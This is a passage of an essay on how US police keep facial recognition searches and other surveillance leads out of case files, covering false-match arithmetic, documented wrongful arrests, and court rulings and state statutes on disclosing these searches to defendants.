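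These laws cover the interception of communications and similar surveillance, so none of them would help somebody whom police found through a plate reader, a face search or a crime forecast. Most software that local police buy works on photographs, locations and police records. Several proposed laws would require disclosure of such tools.

### Telling parallel construction from its neighbours

Parallel construction is easy to confuse with other ways a source can drop out of a case. Suppose federal agents put a tracker on a courier's van without the warrant they need and learn that the van will carry heroin on Friday.

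| Practice | What happens next | What the police report states |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel construction | The agents ask a trooper to find a traffic offence. The trooper stops the van and a dog finds the heroin. | The trooper stopped the van for an unsafe lane change. |
| Evidence laundering | An agent tells a detective where the van is, but not how he knows. The detective assumes that the agent had a warrant and stops the van. | The detective acted on information from a federal agent. |
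| Honest second source | Another force, which knows nothing about the tracker, has already obtained a warrant after a neighbour reported the courier. It searches the van. | The force acted on the neighbour's report and the warrant. |
| Plain omission | The detective who took the neighbour's call also looks up the van in a plate-reader database and does not write this down. | The neighbour reported the courier. |

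The report in the laundering example is true and gives the defence a lead to follow, but the detective's innocence helps the prosecution. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had recalled but not removed from its database. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the officer found because the mistake was careless and isolated. Some law professors use the term "evidence laundering" for the way this reasoning can let prosecutors use evidence that one officer obtained illegally and passed to an unsuspecting colleague. The tracker is a harder case for prosecutors than a clerical error because somebody chose to install it.

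Courts that excuse the detective on these grounds are also inconsistent. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, many of them treat an officer making a traffic stop as knowing what a DEA agent knows, which can justify holding the driver longer. If officers can use each other's knowledge to justify a search, it is hard to see why they should not share responsibility for how a colleague obtained it.

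Both practices can occur in one stop. A trooper who doesn't know that a tracker exists may believe in good faith that the agents acted lawfully, and still agree to write only about the lane change. Despite the trooper's good faith about the tracker, the report is parallel construction because the trooper and the agents meant it to hide the tip.

The timing of concealment matters too. In a Georgia case, a state trooper testified that he had made a whisper stop and wanted the driver to think it was about traffic, so that the driver would not realise an informant had talked. The judge told the defence lawyer that under Supreme Court law this made no difference. The stop meets Human Rights Watch's broad definition of parallel construction, but it is far less serious than a report that deceives the court. Police may have good reason to mislead a suspect at the roadside to protect an informant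 or a continuing investigation, but that reason doesn't justify misleading the judge who later has to rule on the search.

A genuine second source becomes doubtful if the police had it but weren't acting on it. Suppose the neighbour called a month ago, the police filed the report, and a detective applied for a warrant an hour after hearing about the tracker. The application may be entirely accurate, but under *Murray* the question is whether the detective would have applied without the tracker, and the timing suggests not. A judge could settle this with dated records of who knew what and when, such as a database's use log. But a judge who has never heard of the tracker will see only a month-old complaint and a warrant, and will have no reason to investigate. If the police disclose both sources, they may still lose the evidence, but they have not practised parallel construction.

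Police can omit a tool from a case file without staging anything, and often without planning to. A detective may leave out a plate-reader search because it added nothing, because the form has no box for it, or because the department tells officers not to mention such tools. In the last case, omission is hard to distinguish from parallel construction. An officer in a Florida stingray unit testified that the unit preferred methods it wouldn't mind revealing. If the unit chose those methods from the start, it did nothing deceptive. If it found a suspect with the stingray and then looked for another route to the same person to hide the device's use, that was parallel construction, even if every sentence in the file was true.

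Leaving a search out of the record can harm an innocent person more than a cover story would. A wall stop that finds heroin in a van usually hides how police found real evidence. But if a detective's plate-reader search had shown the van in another county at the time of a crime, omitting the result would hide evidence that police had the wrong driver. The Brady duty covers the result whether the detective concealed it or forgot it, but the prosecutor can't hand over a result that nobody recorded.

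## Facial recognition searches that never reach the case file

Some police forces keep internal records of their face searches, which makes these searches easier to study than unrecorded plate-reader lookups. Journalists have compared those records with arrest reports and court files. Lawyers suing over wrongful arrests have also reconstructed individual searches. The most detailed reconstruction so far is in the Florida suit of Robert Dillon, the Fort Myers man whom police accused of trying to lure a child.

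### One search, from the camera to the warrant

The following summary of the search is based on the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives one side's account but quotes police notes and the warrant application.

1. Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. In the photographs, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that these became the probe images.
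2. Face-recognition software converted the probe image into a template, a set of numbers that describes a face. It compared this template with those of the photographs in its gallery, the store of known faces, and gave each comparison a similarity score.
3. The software returned the faces with the highest scores. Such a candidate list can contain dozens or even hundreds of people, depending on the settings.
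4. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, emailed a result to Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator in Jacksonville Beach. O'Connell's notes describe it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.
5. O'Connell requested a photo line-up with Dillon in it. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was 100% sure of Dillon.
6. At the end of July 2024, after six months in which nothing was added to the file, O'Connell requested a warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

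Information disappeared at almost every step.

| Stage | What police had | What the judge read |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Poor photographs of a screen | That police had submitted photos to the software |
| Comparison | A similarity score on the software's own scale | A "93% match" |
| Candidate list | Dillon's name and any other candidates | Dillon's name |
| Line-up | A pick by a manager who had been busy and had not heard all that the man said to the girl | A pick by a witness with "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
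| Other checks | A plate-reader search that found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county | Nothing |

The manager had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell phoned him, Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell left the call out of the investigation file and the warrant application. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reported that prosecutors have since dropped the charges and that Dillon's record is clear.

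Dillon at least learned that software had picked him out, because the application mentioned it. In many cases, mention of the software drops out at the fourth step, when an analyst passes on a name with nothing to show how police got it. If the detective then holds a line-up, the case file can truthfully start with the witness, as Ray Dunn's did.

### Ten innocent people in a million photographs

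A search compares one face with a great many others, so even a small false match rate can produce several wrong names. This rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software scores as a match. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the software counts two faces as the same person.

Suppose that the gallery holds a million photographs, each of a different person, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of innocent people on the candidate list is

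1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the culprit's photograph is in the gallery and the software finds it, the list has about eleven names and one is right. If his photograph is not in the gallery, the list has about ten names and all of them are wrong. The two lists look the same to the detective. If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, a name picked at random from the list has less than a 5% chance of being his.

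A detective wouldn't pick at random. With a clear image, the culprit usually scores well above the look-alikes, and a good algorithm comparing clear photographs can achieve a much lower false match rate than the one in this example. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University's law school told the Washington Post that the software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But she said nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

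Police can't solve the problem just by raising the score threshold. With a threshold high enough to cut the false match rate to 1 in 10 million, a search of a million photos produces a false match only about one time in ten. But a blurred picture of the culprit may also score below that threshold, so the search finds nobody. Police with a poor image therefore have a reason to accept lower scores, even though poor images make it hardest to tell look-alikes from the culprit.

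A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more look-alikes. Florida's shared system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could search it. At the rate in the example, one search would produce about 385 false matches, though some people would appear more than once because the system holds both mugshots and driving-licence photographs.

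Patrick Grother, who oversees biometric testing at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, told the Washington Post that leading facial recognition programs are more likely to misidentify people of colour, women and the elderly. If the false match rate is five times higher within one group, a search for someone from that group will return about five times as many innocent people from it.

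A detective can't tell from the similarity score which name is right. A score of 93% measures how close two templates are on a scale that the software's maker chose, not the chance that the photographs show the same person. Three candidates on one list could all score 93%, but at most one of them can be the person police are looking for. O'Connell's notes and the warrant application called the score "a 93% match", which a judge could easily read as near certainty.

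An analyst reviewing the list can remove some of the errors, but not reliably. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated versions of the task. In an earlier Jacksonville case, from 2015, the software rated its match to Willie Allen Lynch as low-confidence. An analyst still sent detectives his photograph and criminal history, identifying him as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough information before trial to challenge it.

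### Why the witness's choice adds so little

In an ordinary line-up, police place their suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent who look roughly like him. If the suspect is innocent too, he should be no more likely than the fillers to resemble the culprit, so a witness is unlikely to pick him by chance.

This reasoning fails for a face search because, as with Ray Dunn, the search selects people for looking like the culprit. The fillers look like the candidate, so they resemble the culprit less closely than he does. An honest witness with a fairly accurate memory will tend to choose the candidate whether or not he is guilty.

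An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. The list has eleven names and one culprit, so each person on it has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being guilty. In this example, a witness picks a guilty man out of a line-up 60% of the time.

| How police came to suspect an innocent man | Chance that the witness picks him | Effect of a pick on the odds of guilt | Chance of guilt after the pick |
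|---|---|---|---|
| A tip that had nothing to do with his looks | 10% | Multiplies them by 6 | 38% |
| A face search | 50% | Multiplies them by 1.2 | 11% |

A judge who doesn't know about the search will treat the pick as though it belonged in the first row. One who knows about the search but not about this effect may make the worse mistake of counting the match and the pick as two pieces of evidence. O'Connell's application encouraged that mistake by describing the man the manager chose as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology".

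The witness's pick still has some value, because the witness may remember something the camera missed, such as a scar, and reject the candidate. Police could make the pick stronger evidence by using a face search to choose the fillers from people who were in prison at the time of the crime, so that everyone in the line-up resembled the culprit about equally. But the usual safeguard, a confident witness who knew the man, isn't enough. The Jacksonville Beach manager had seen the culprit in her restaurant several times and was still wrong.

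The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the look-alike from a photo line-up. In others, an officer made the comparison. Detroit police no longer seek arrest warrants based only on a face match and a line-up. They accepted this rule to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. Indiana has a similar law.

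### How the search drops out of the paperwork

The Post's investigation, published in October 2024, is the broadest evidence of how often police leave face searches out of case files. Over six months, its reporters approached more than 100 departments that had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition software to identify suspects. More than 40 supplied some data, and 30 of those provided arrest reports and warrants covering over 1,000 cases in 15 states in the previous four years. The reporters then searched court records for mentions of the software and, where they could, asked the defendants or their lawyers, the vast majority of whom did not know it had been used.

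Officers usually left the software out of their reports by using a vague phrase or crediting someone else with the identification. Police in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had identified a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photos. In Pflugerville, Texas, they wrote that they had learned a shoplifting suspect's name from "investigative databases". In Coral Springs, where officers follow instructions to leave out the searches, the department attached a message to each result: "Please do not document this investigative lead."

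The wording can mislead a judge. A detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, swore in 2022 that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, a 28-year-old who lived in Atlanta. The source was face-recognition software, but officers normally use such a phrase for an informant, and a judge can ask how an informant knows something and whether he has been right before. Reid spent six days in jail, accused of buying luxury purses with stolen cards in a state he said he had never visited. His lawyer got the case dismissed by pointing out that Reid has a mole on his face and the man in the picture does not.

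In Miami, the Post compared the police department's search logs with court records. Police there ran 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, about a dozen, learned about the software. Carlos Martinez, the county's chief public defender, had no idea how many of his clients were among those arrested until the Post showed him a list.

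Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the state attorney, said that Miami police had also not told her office about the searches in the vast majority of cases, so her staff could not have disclosed them. In January 2024 Armando Aguilar, an assistant police chief, told a congressional panel that his department was the first to be completely transparent about the technology. In July, after seeing the Post's findings, he acknowledged that officers may not always have informed prosecutors. The police and prosecutors announced clearer rules for future cases, but the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 old ones.

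These figures have limits, some of which the Post acknowledged. It could not contact everyone, so some defendants may have heard about the software without any trace in the public record. Police labels were also unreliable. Miami's data listed a "Positive ID" in some cases where the victim already knew the suspect, and the department said that officers sometimes used the software only to find a known person's social media accounts, but not how often. Leaving such searches out of a report is much less serious than hiding how police got a name, and the 7% figure doesn't separate the two. The departments that answered aren't a random sample, and those that refused may well disclose less. The investigation shows that non-disclosure was routine in many places, but it doesn't give a national rate.

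### Searches that somebody else ran

A department's logs contain only its own searches. When another agency or a private company runs the software, the detective may never see the candidate list and may not know what kind of search it was.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, traces how her name reached the police. A bank investigator sent a picture of the culprit to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from such software, but not who had run it or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in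 the first county's case. That account left out the software and made the first county's suspicion look like a reason to suspect her in the other two.

New York police investigating a case of public lewdness in early 2025 sent a surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which is supposed to search only the department's arrest and parole photographs. The section found no match. A few hours later the detective attributed a possible match to the section, but according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), internal records show that it came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. The match led to the arrest of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

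The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in the city, doesn't know how the second unit found a face when the first could not. The second unit may have searched other photographs, which the department's policy forbids without a senior officer's approval, or altered the picture. Evidence of either would have helped Williams's lawyer challenge the match, but a lawyer who reads a file that credits the usual section has no reason to ask. The Society asked the inspector general for the police to investigate. It also described a 2024 case in which a fire marshal ran a photograph of a student protester through the fire department's software and emailed the result to a police detective. The judge in that case, Morales, noted that police rules did not permit such a wide search.

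Private searches are even harder to trace. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after the Peppermill casino's software matched his face. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). In New Orleans, police reportedly made dozens of arrests with the help of live alerts from Project NOLA, a privately run camera network, despite a city ordinance that restricts the technology (AI Incident Database, *Facial recognition systems*). Casinos and private camera networks have no Brady duty, so prosecutors have no candidate list or match score to disclose unless police ask for them.

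### How many wrongful arrests

The Department of Justice's 2024 figure of seven wrongful arrests is out of date. Yu and Wessler listed 14 by April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. The 15 include Dillon, Killinger, Trevis Williams and Christopher Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested in August 2021. At least two more cases are not on the ACLU's list, which brings the total to at least 17. One is that of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, and the other is that of a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

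Nick's is the third recent wrongful arrest involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which also ran the search in Dillon's case. The other man, Jalil Richardson, was arrested after somebody sold a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park in April 2025 and the office's software scored him as an 85% match to the seller. He lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

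Seventeen is a small number compared with the 2,500 searches in Miami alone, as a defender of the technology could reasonably point out, but cases like Dunn's never make the list. Even cases that do can take years to become public, as the dates in the ACLU's complaint show.

| Person | Where the case came from | Arrest | Public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 months |
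| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 months |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 months |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |

The short gaps at the bottom don't mean that cases now come out faster, because a 2025 arrest that takes four years to become public isn't on any list yet. Only 1 in 16 people in Miami learned about the software, but the known cases are probably a larger share of wrongful arrests than that, because an innocent person has more reason than a guilty one to find out how police got his name. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the total by 16.

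Basic checks would have cleared most of these people. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although tattoos covered his arms, and Porcha Woodruff in 2023 although she was eight months pregnant. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to somebody else. At least six of the 17 lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that one of them, Angela Lipps, spent six months in jail and is suing over a Fargo police investigation that, she alleges, treated the match as probable cause. Distance is an unusually good test of a face match, because look-alikes can come from anywhere the gallery covers, while the culprit must have been at the scene.

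### The Kentucky ruling

In Osorio's suit, Judge Meredith ruled on November 6, 2026, that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on an uncorroborated AI match. The ruling is the clearest judicial statement so far on arrests of this kind, and it also addressed what the detective had left out.

A man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, in August 2024. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face-recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. The lawsuit against Kilmer alleges that the two men looked very different, apart from both being Black and having facial hair, and does not explain why he chose Osorio.

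The second face was evidence in Osorio's favour because at least one of the two matches had to be wrong, which showed that the software could be wrong about this picture. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture of how he arrived at the conclusion", according to ID Tech. Courts have long let people challenge a warrant on the ground that an officer knowingly or recklessly left out important facts. The judge adds those facts back and asks whether the application would still have shown probable cause.

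A police force that keeps face searches out of its paperwork should worry more about this reasoning than about the quotable line on AI. A detective who writes that a witness picked the suspect might claim to have satisfied the rule against relying on AI alone, because he has cited more than an uncorroborated match, but he would still have left out the face search that makes the witness's pick weak.

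The ruling has limited legal force for now. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith was deciding whether the suit could continue, a stage at which judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

### Whether a lead belongs in the report

Five departments told the Post that they were justified in not disclosing the searches. Some said that they never arrest anyone on a computer match alone, so they have no duty to disclose one. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville said that detectives use many tools and that it was "not protocol to list each of those tools, databases, or techniques". This is reasonable for many searches, since nobody expects a report to mention every phone directory that a detective opened. If software suggests a name, and police then find the victim's wallet in that person's flat, the wallet is much stronger evidence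 than the match.

Unlike a phone directory, a face search affects what a witness sees, because it determines whose picture goes into the line-up. A judge can't properly weigh the witness's choice without knowing about the search. Police can keep an informant's name secret, but they normally tell the judge that they used one and why they believe him. A sentence stating that software suggested the suspect, and giving the image quality and the number of candidates, would similarly inform the judge about a face search.

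The claim that police never rely on a match alone is also often untrue. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarises a follow-up that the Post published in January 2025. Of the 40 departments that shared records, 23 gave enough detail to judge, and 15 of those had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The figures don't show how common the practice was within each department. Written rules against the practice, like the one in Florence, can also lack detail. Jacksonville Beach's policy called results "strictly investigative leads" but didn't say what police must find before they hold a line-up or ask for a warrant.

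Biometric Update, an industry trade publication, blames the police rather than the software, which it suggests may be too good at finding people who look like the suspect. Officers did ignore alibis and obvious physical differences, but the two problems are connected. Because the software is good at finding look-alikes, its mistakes pass the check detectives use most often, and officers who don't understand this will think they have corroborated the match.

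Police also argue that the tool solves cases, and sometimes it clearly helps. When a stranger commits a crime and the only evidence is a video, a search that narrows a million people to eleven could make the case solvable, provided that detectives then check all eleven. The best available figures are from Miami, where there was about one arrest for every 13 searches and one conviction for every 50. They don't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway, and in some the victim had already named the suspect. An arrest also doesn't mean that a case is solved, since prosecutors later dropped the charges against both Dillon and Richardson.

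A fair test would compare similar cases with and without a search, and record whether each name the search produced was right. Police forces could do much of this from their own records if they kept them. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells agencies to record every face-recognition examination, partly because of the rules on evidence that favours the accused. Forces that tell officers not to document these leads can't easily show a court, or find out for themselves, how often the leads were right.

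## Duties to tell the defendant

Most American states have no statute on what police must tell a defendant about a facial recognition search. Disclosure instead depends on the Brady duty to disclose favourable evidence and each state's general discovery rules. Lawyers wrote these rules with witnesses, documents and laboratory tests in mind. They are a poor fit for a software lead that the jury will never hear about, and courts in Florida and New Jersey have reached opposite results.

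### Lynch's other look-alikes

Willie Allen Lynch, whom a Jacksonville analyst picked out from low-confidence matches in 2015, nearly went to trial without knowing about the software. Pretrial documents did not mention it, and his lawyer learned of it eight days before the trial, according to the ABA Journal. The program had returned four other possible matches. The analyst judged that they were not the drug seller and did not forward them to the detectives. Lynch asked for the photographs, the trial judge refused, and after the jury convicted him he received an eight-year sentence. His appeal seems to have been the first to argue that a face search had produced Brady material, according to the law-review note *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*

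Florida's First District Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Lynch had to show a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the verdict, and the judges held that he could not because he had not shown that the other people looked like the seller. Criminal Legal News pointed out that neither Lynch nor his appeal lawyer had seen the photographs. The court was therefore asking them to describe pictures that the state had kept from them.

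The court's better argument was that the jurors had compared the officers' photograph of the seller with Lynch himself. But the software had picked Lynch as a look-alike, so the jurors would probably have seen a resemblance whether or not he was guilty. Seeing the other four look-alikes might have shown them how little a resemblance proved.

EFF and the ACLU argued to the Florida Supreme Court that if a witness had picked Lynch from a line-up and added that other people in it also looked like the criminal, prosecutors would have had to tell the defence, which could then have investigated those people. The court declined to hear the case. The comparison is imperfect, since a witness has seen the culprit and the software has only compared photographs, but the defence could use a list of possible matches from either one to look for somebody else who might have committed the crime.

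### What Arteaga asked for

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, taking $8,950 and hitting an employee with his pistol. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a still, ran it through facial recognition software and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from photo line-ups, though one of them had not been in the shop during the robbery and relied on the footage and an earlier visit. Arteaga said he had been with relatives in New York state and had never been to New Jersey.

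His lawyers requested thirteen items. Prosecutors supplied two: the matched photograph with its score, and the top ten candidates for each still. They also gave the defence the stills and the analyst's handwritten notes. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the rest. She considered the search "not Brady material" because it had produced only a photograph that resembled the robber, and because the witnesses had supplied the probable cause. She also held that prosecutors did not control the New York police's records.

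In *State v. Arteaga* (June 2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the trial judge, finding that the missing items bore on the witnesses' identifications, the quality of the investigation and the possibility that someone else was guilty. If the software had suggested the wrong man, the line-up shown to the witnesses did not include the robber. The judges also treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. Prosecutors had argued that Arteaga could subpoena the material himself, but the judges put the burden on the state because the technology was new and no New Jersey court had tested it.

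The two courts were answering slightly different questions. The Florida judges were reviewing a finished trial, and asked whether the photographs would probably have changed its result. The New Jersey judges were deciding what the defence needed to prepare for trial, under state rules that entitle defendants to broad discovery of anything relevant. The question asked before trial is much fairer to a defendant, because whether another candidate is a plausible culprit depends on where he was that day, and the defence can't find that out without his name.

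The *Arteaga* judges rejected one defence request, to bar the witnesses' identifications if the material was never handed over. They reasoned that a line-up is fair if the suspect doesn't stand out from the others, whatever led police to choose him. But a suspect whom software chose for resembling the culprit will tend to stand out to an honest witness even among reasonable fillers.

### The plea that followed

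On appeal, the state had not claimed that it was unable to get the material. Back in the trial court, prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then, Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, and no judge had to decide how to penalize the state for disobeying the order.

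The ruling helped some people. Arteaga told New Jersey Monitor that a stranger in a courthouse cell had hugged him and said he was going home because of Arteaga's case. But Tamar Lerer, who heads the forensic science unit at the state public defender's office, described a "systemic problem" of non-compliance. Defence lawyers who asked for the material were told they could subpoena it themselves, an answer the appeal court had rejected. Her account comes from the defence side and includes no count of cases. The attorney general's office could not have supplied a count either, because it did not track how many agencies in the state used the technology.

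### The New Jersey Supreme Court's minimum

In June 2026 New Jersey's highest court narrowed *Arteaga* but made part of it more secure. Tybear Miles is accused of a 2021 murder in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram account. An officer ran the profile picture through face-recognition software, which returned Miles and other people. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later identified him in video from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

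The State of New Jersey argued in its brief that the software was irrelevant and that the informant's tip would "inevitably" have led officers to the same witnesses. This is a stronger argument for nondisclosure than the one in *Arteaga*, because the police started with a nickname from a person and used the software to find the legal name. The New Jersey Public Defender (2025) countered that details of a search can be exculpatory by exposing a careless investigation or by pointing to other suspects.

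In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), all seven justices of the New Jersey Supreme Court sided mainly with the defence. The ruling requires prosecutors to identify the software and explain how police used it, even though they do not plan to mention it at trial. The court noted that one search had ranked Miles eighth of ten, behind people the software rated as closer matches. It rejected the idea that every defendant automatically gets all thirteen items, and reversed the order to hand over source code. If the state shows good reason to protect proprietary material, a defendant must show a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer had told the justices that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

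| What the defence requested | *Arteaga*, 2023 | *Miles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Ordered | Ordered |
| Source code | Ordered | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |
| Facial features measured and their weights | Ordered | Only on the same showing, if proprietary |
| Error rates and federal test results | Ordered | Key measures ordered, including published error rates |
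| Original and edited probe images | Ordered | Ordered |
| Matched photograph and top candidates, with scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Meaning of the scores | Ordered | Ordered |
| Details of the photo database | Ordered | Basic information ordered |
| Analyst's report, name and training | Ordered | Ordered |

The *Miles* list would have given someone like Ray Dunn most of what he needed. His lawyer needs the poor-quality still, the two names above his and the order of events much more than the code. But a defendant may struggle to explain why published error rates are inadequate, especially without money for an expert. Arteaga had an expert, whose detailed statement persuaded the appeal court.

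The justices tied their order to the facts of the case but said that such basic information will "in most cases" be the minimum for a fair trial. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, reads this as a duty to disclose any use of the technology in an investigation, which goes slightly further than the court did. The justices also left the penalty for non-compliance to the trial judge, which may soon matter to Miles. Prosecutors had given him four pages of search results, but the state police, when asked, had no record of any request under his name or case number, and nobody had established who ran the searches.

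### Rulings that kept the result out

A defendant can get an algorithm's result excluded without getting it disclosed, and vice versa. The Minnesota case in which a judge excluded a face match began in May 2020, when a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul during the unrest after George Floyd's murder. An analyst ran a still of him through the program FaceVACS, got 20 booking photographs, ruled out several and judged by eye that the man was possibly Gerald Archambault. She did not keep the results.

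Minnesota judges admit new scientific evidence only if specialists generally accept the method and it was reliably applied. After a day-long hearing, Judge Andrew Gordon ruled in September 2024 that neither the software nor the analyst's process met this test. He wrote that the software was "designed to produce possibilities". He excluded the match but let the prosecution continue, because a separate tip had also named Archambault. He took no action on the defence's complaints about discovery, reasoning that they concerned a technology he had just excluded. That is sensible for the purposes of the trial, but the unsaved photographs might have pointed to another suspect even if no jury heard about the match.

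Manjeet Rege, who testified as an expert at the hearing, disagreed with the sceptics. In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, Rege argued that the technology is no longer experimental and that police should use it as an investigative tool, not as a "smoking gun". Gordon's ruling doesn't prevent this. A list of 20 people can be a useful starting point even if it is poor evidence against any one of them.

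The Cleveland murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert concerns a warrant to search his home. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025) describes more evidence than the Clearview result, which Gizmodo had reported as the only basis for the search. City cameras filmed the shooting on February 14, 2024, and showed the gunman running back towards a particular address. Six days later, officers watching a live feed saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the same area for a shop. They sent stills from the shop to a regional intelligence office, which ran them through Clearview and reported a "likely match" to Tolbert, who was on parole at that address.

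Detective Michael Legg wrote in his warrant application that police had "received an identification" from the office. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the printed warning that results were only leads. Officers searched the flat and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit like the gunman's.

The judge who heard Tolbert's challenge likened the intelligence office to an anonymous informant and excluded everything. His written entry, *State of Ohio vs. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2025), gives no reasons. Prosecutors said the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility" of convicting Tolbert, The Record reported. In September 2025 the appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case back. The trial judge had not decided whether Legg knowingly or recklessly misled the court, or whether the rest of the application would still have justified the warrant, as *Franks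 v. Delaware* (1978) requires. The appeal judges did not hold that the warrant was valid.

The trial court then excluded the evidence a second time, and prosecutors appealed again. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in April with other groups, defends the new order. Its main factual point is that the building contains several flats and only the software result linked the suspect to Tolbert's. Prosecutors answer that the front door the suspect used opens directly into that flat. A police report records this, but Legg left it out of the application too.

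Legg could have largely avoided this dispute by writing that software had suggested Tolbert, that he was on parole at the address the gunman had run towards, and that officers had since watched a man resembling the gunman use the door to his flat. A judge might well have signed that warrant, and the pistol would now be much harder to challenge as evidence. Tolbert could bring his challenge only because the prosecutor eventually told his lawyers about the software search. Few defendants in the Washington Post's survey learned of such searches in their own cases.

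### Statutes that require disclosure

A few legislatures have put the duty to tell defendants into statute, rather than leaving judges to find it in older rules. Washington State did so in 2020, and Colorado adopted similar wording in 2022. Maryland's 2024 law is more specific and places the duty on prosecutors.

| State | Who must tell the defendant | When | What | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
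| Washington and Colorado | The agency that used the software | In a timely manner before trial | That it used the software on the defendant | No specific penalty |
| Maryland | The prosecutor | Under the ordinary discovery deadlines | The systems and databases used, and results that led to further steps | The judge can use the ordinary discovery sanctions |
| New Jersey (court ruling) | The prosecutor | During pretrial discovery | The basic items in *Miles* | The trial judge decides |

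The Colorado wording is weak because it requires disclosure "before trial", and most defendants never have a trial. An agency could plan to disclose a search a month before trial, and the defendant could plead guilty long before then without the agency having missed any deadline. Maryland's approach is better because prosecutors in its main trial courts normally have 30 days to disclose from the defence lawyer's or defendant's first appearance, though a plea can still come sooner. A rule requiring disclosure before any plea would prevent this problem.

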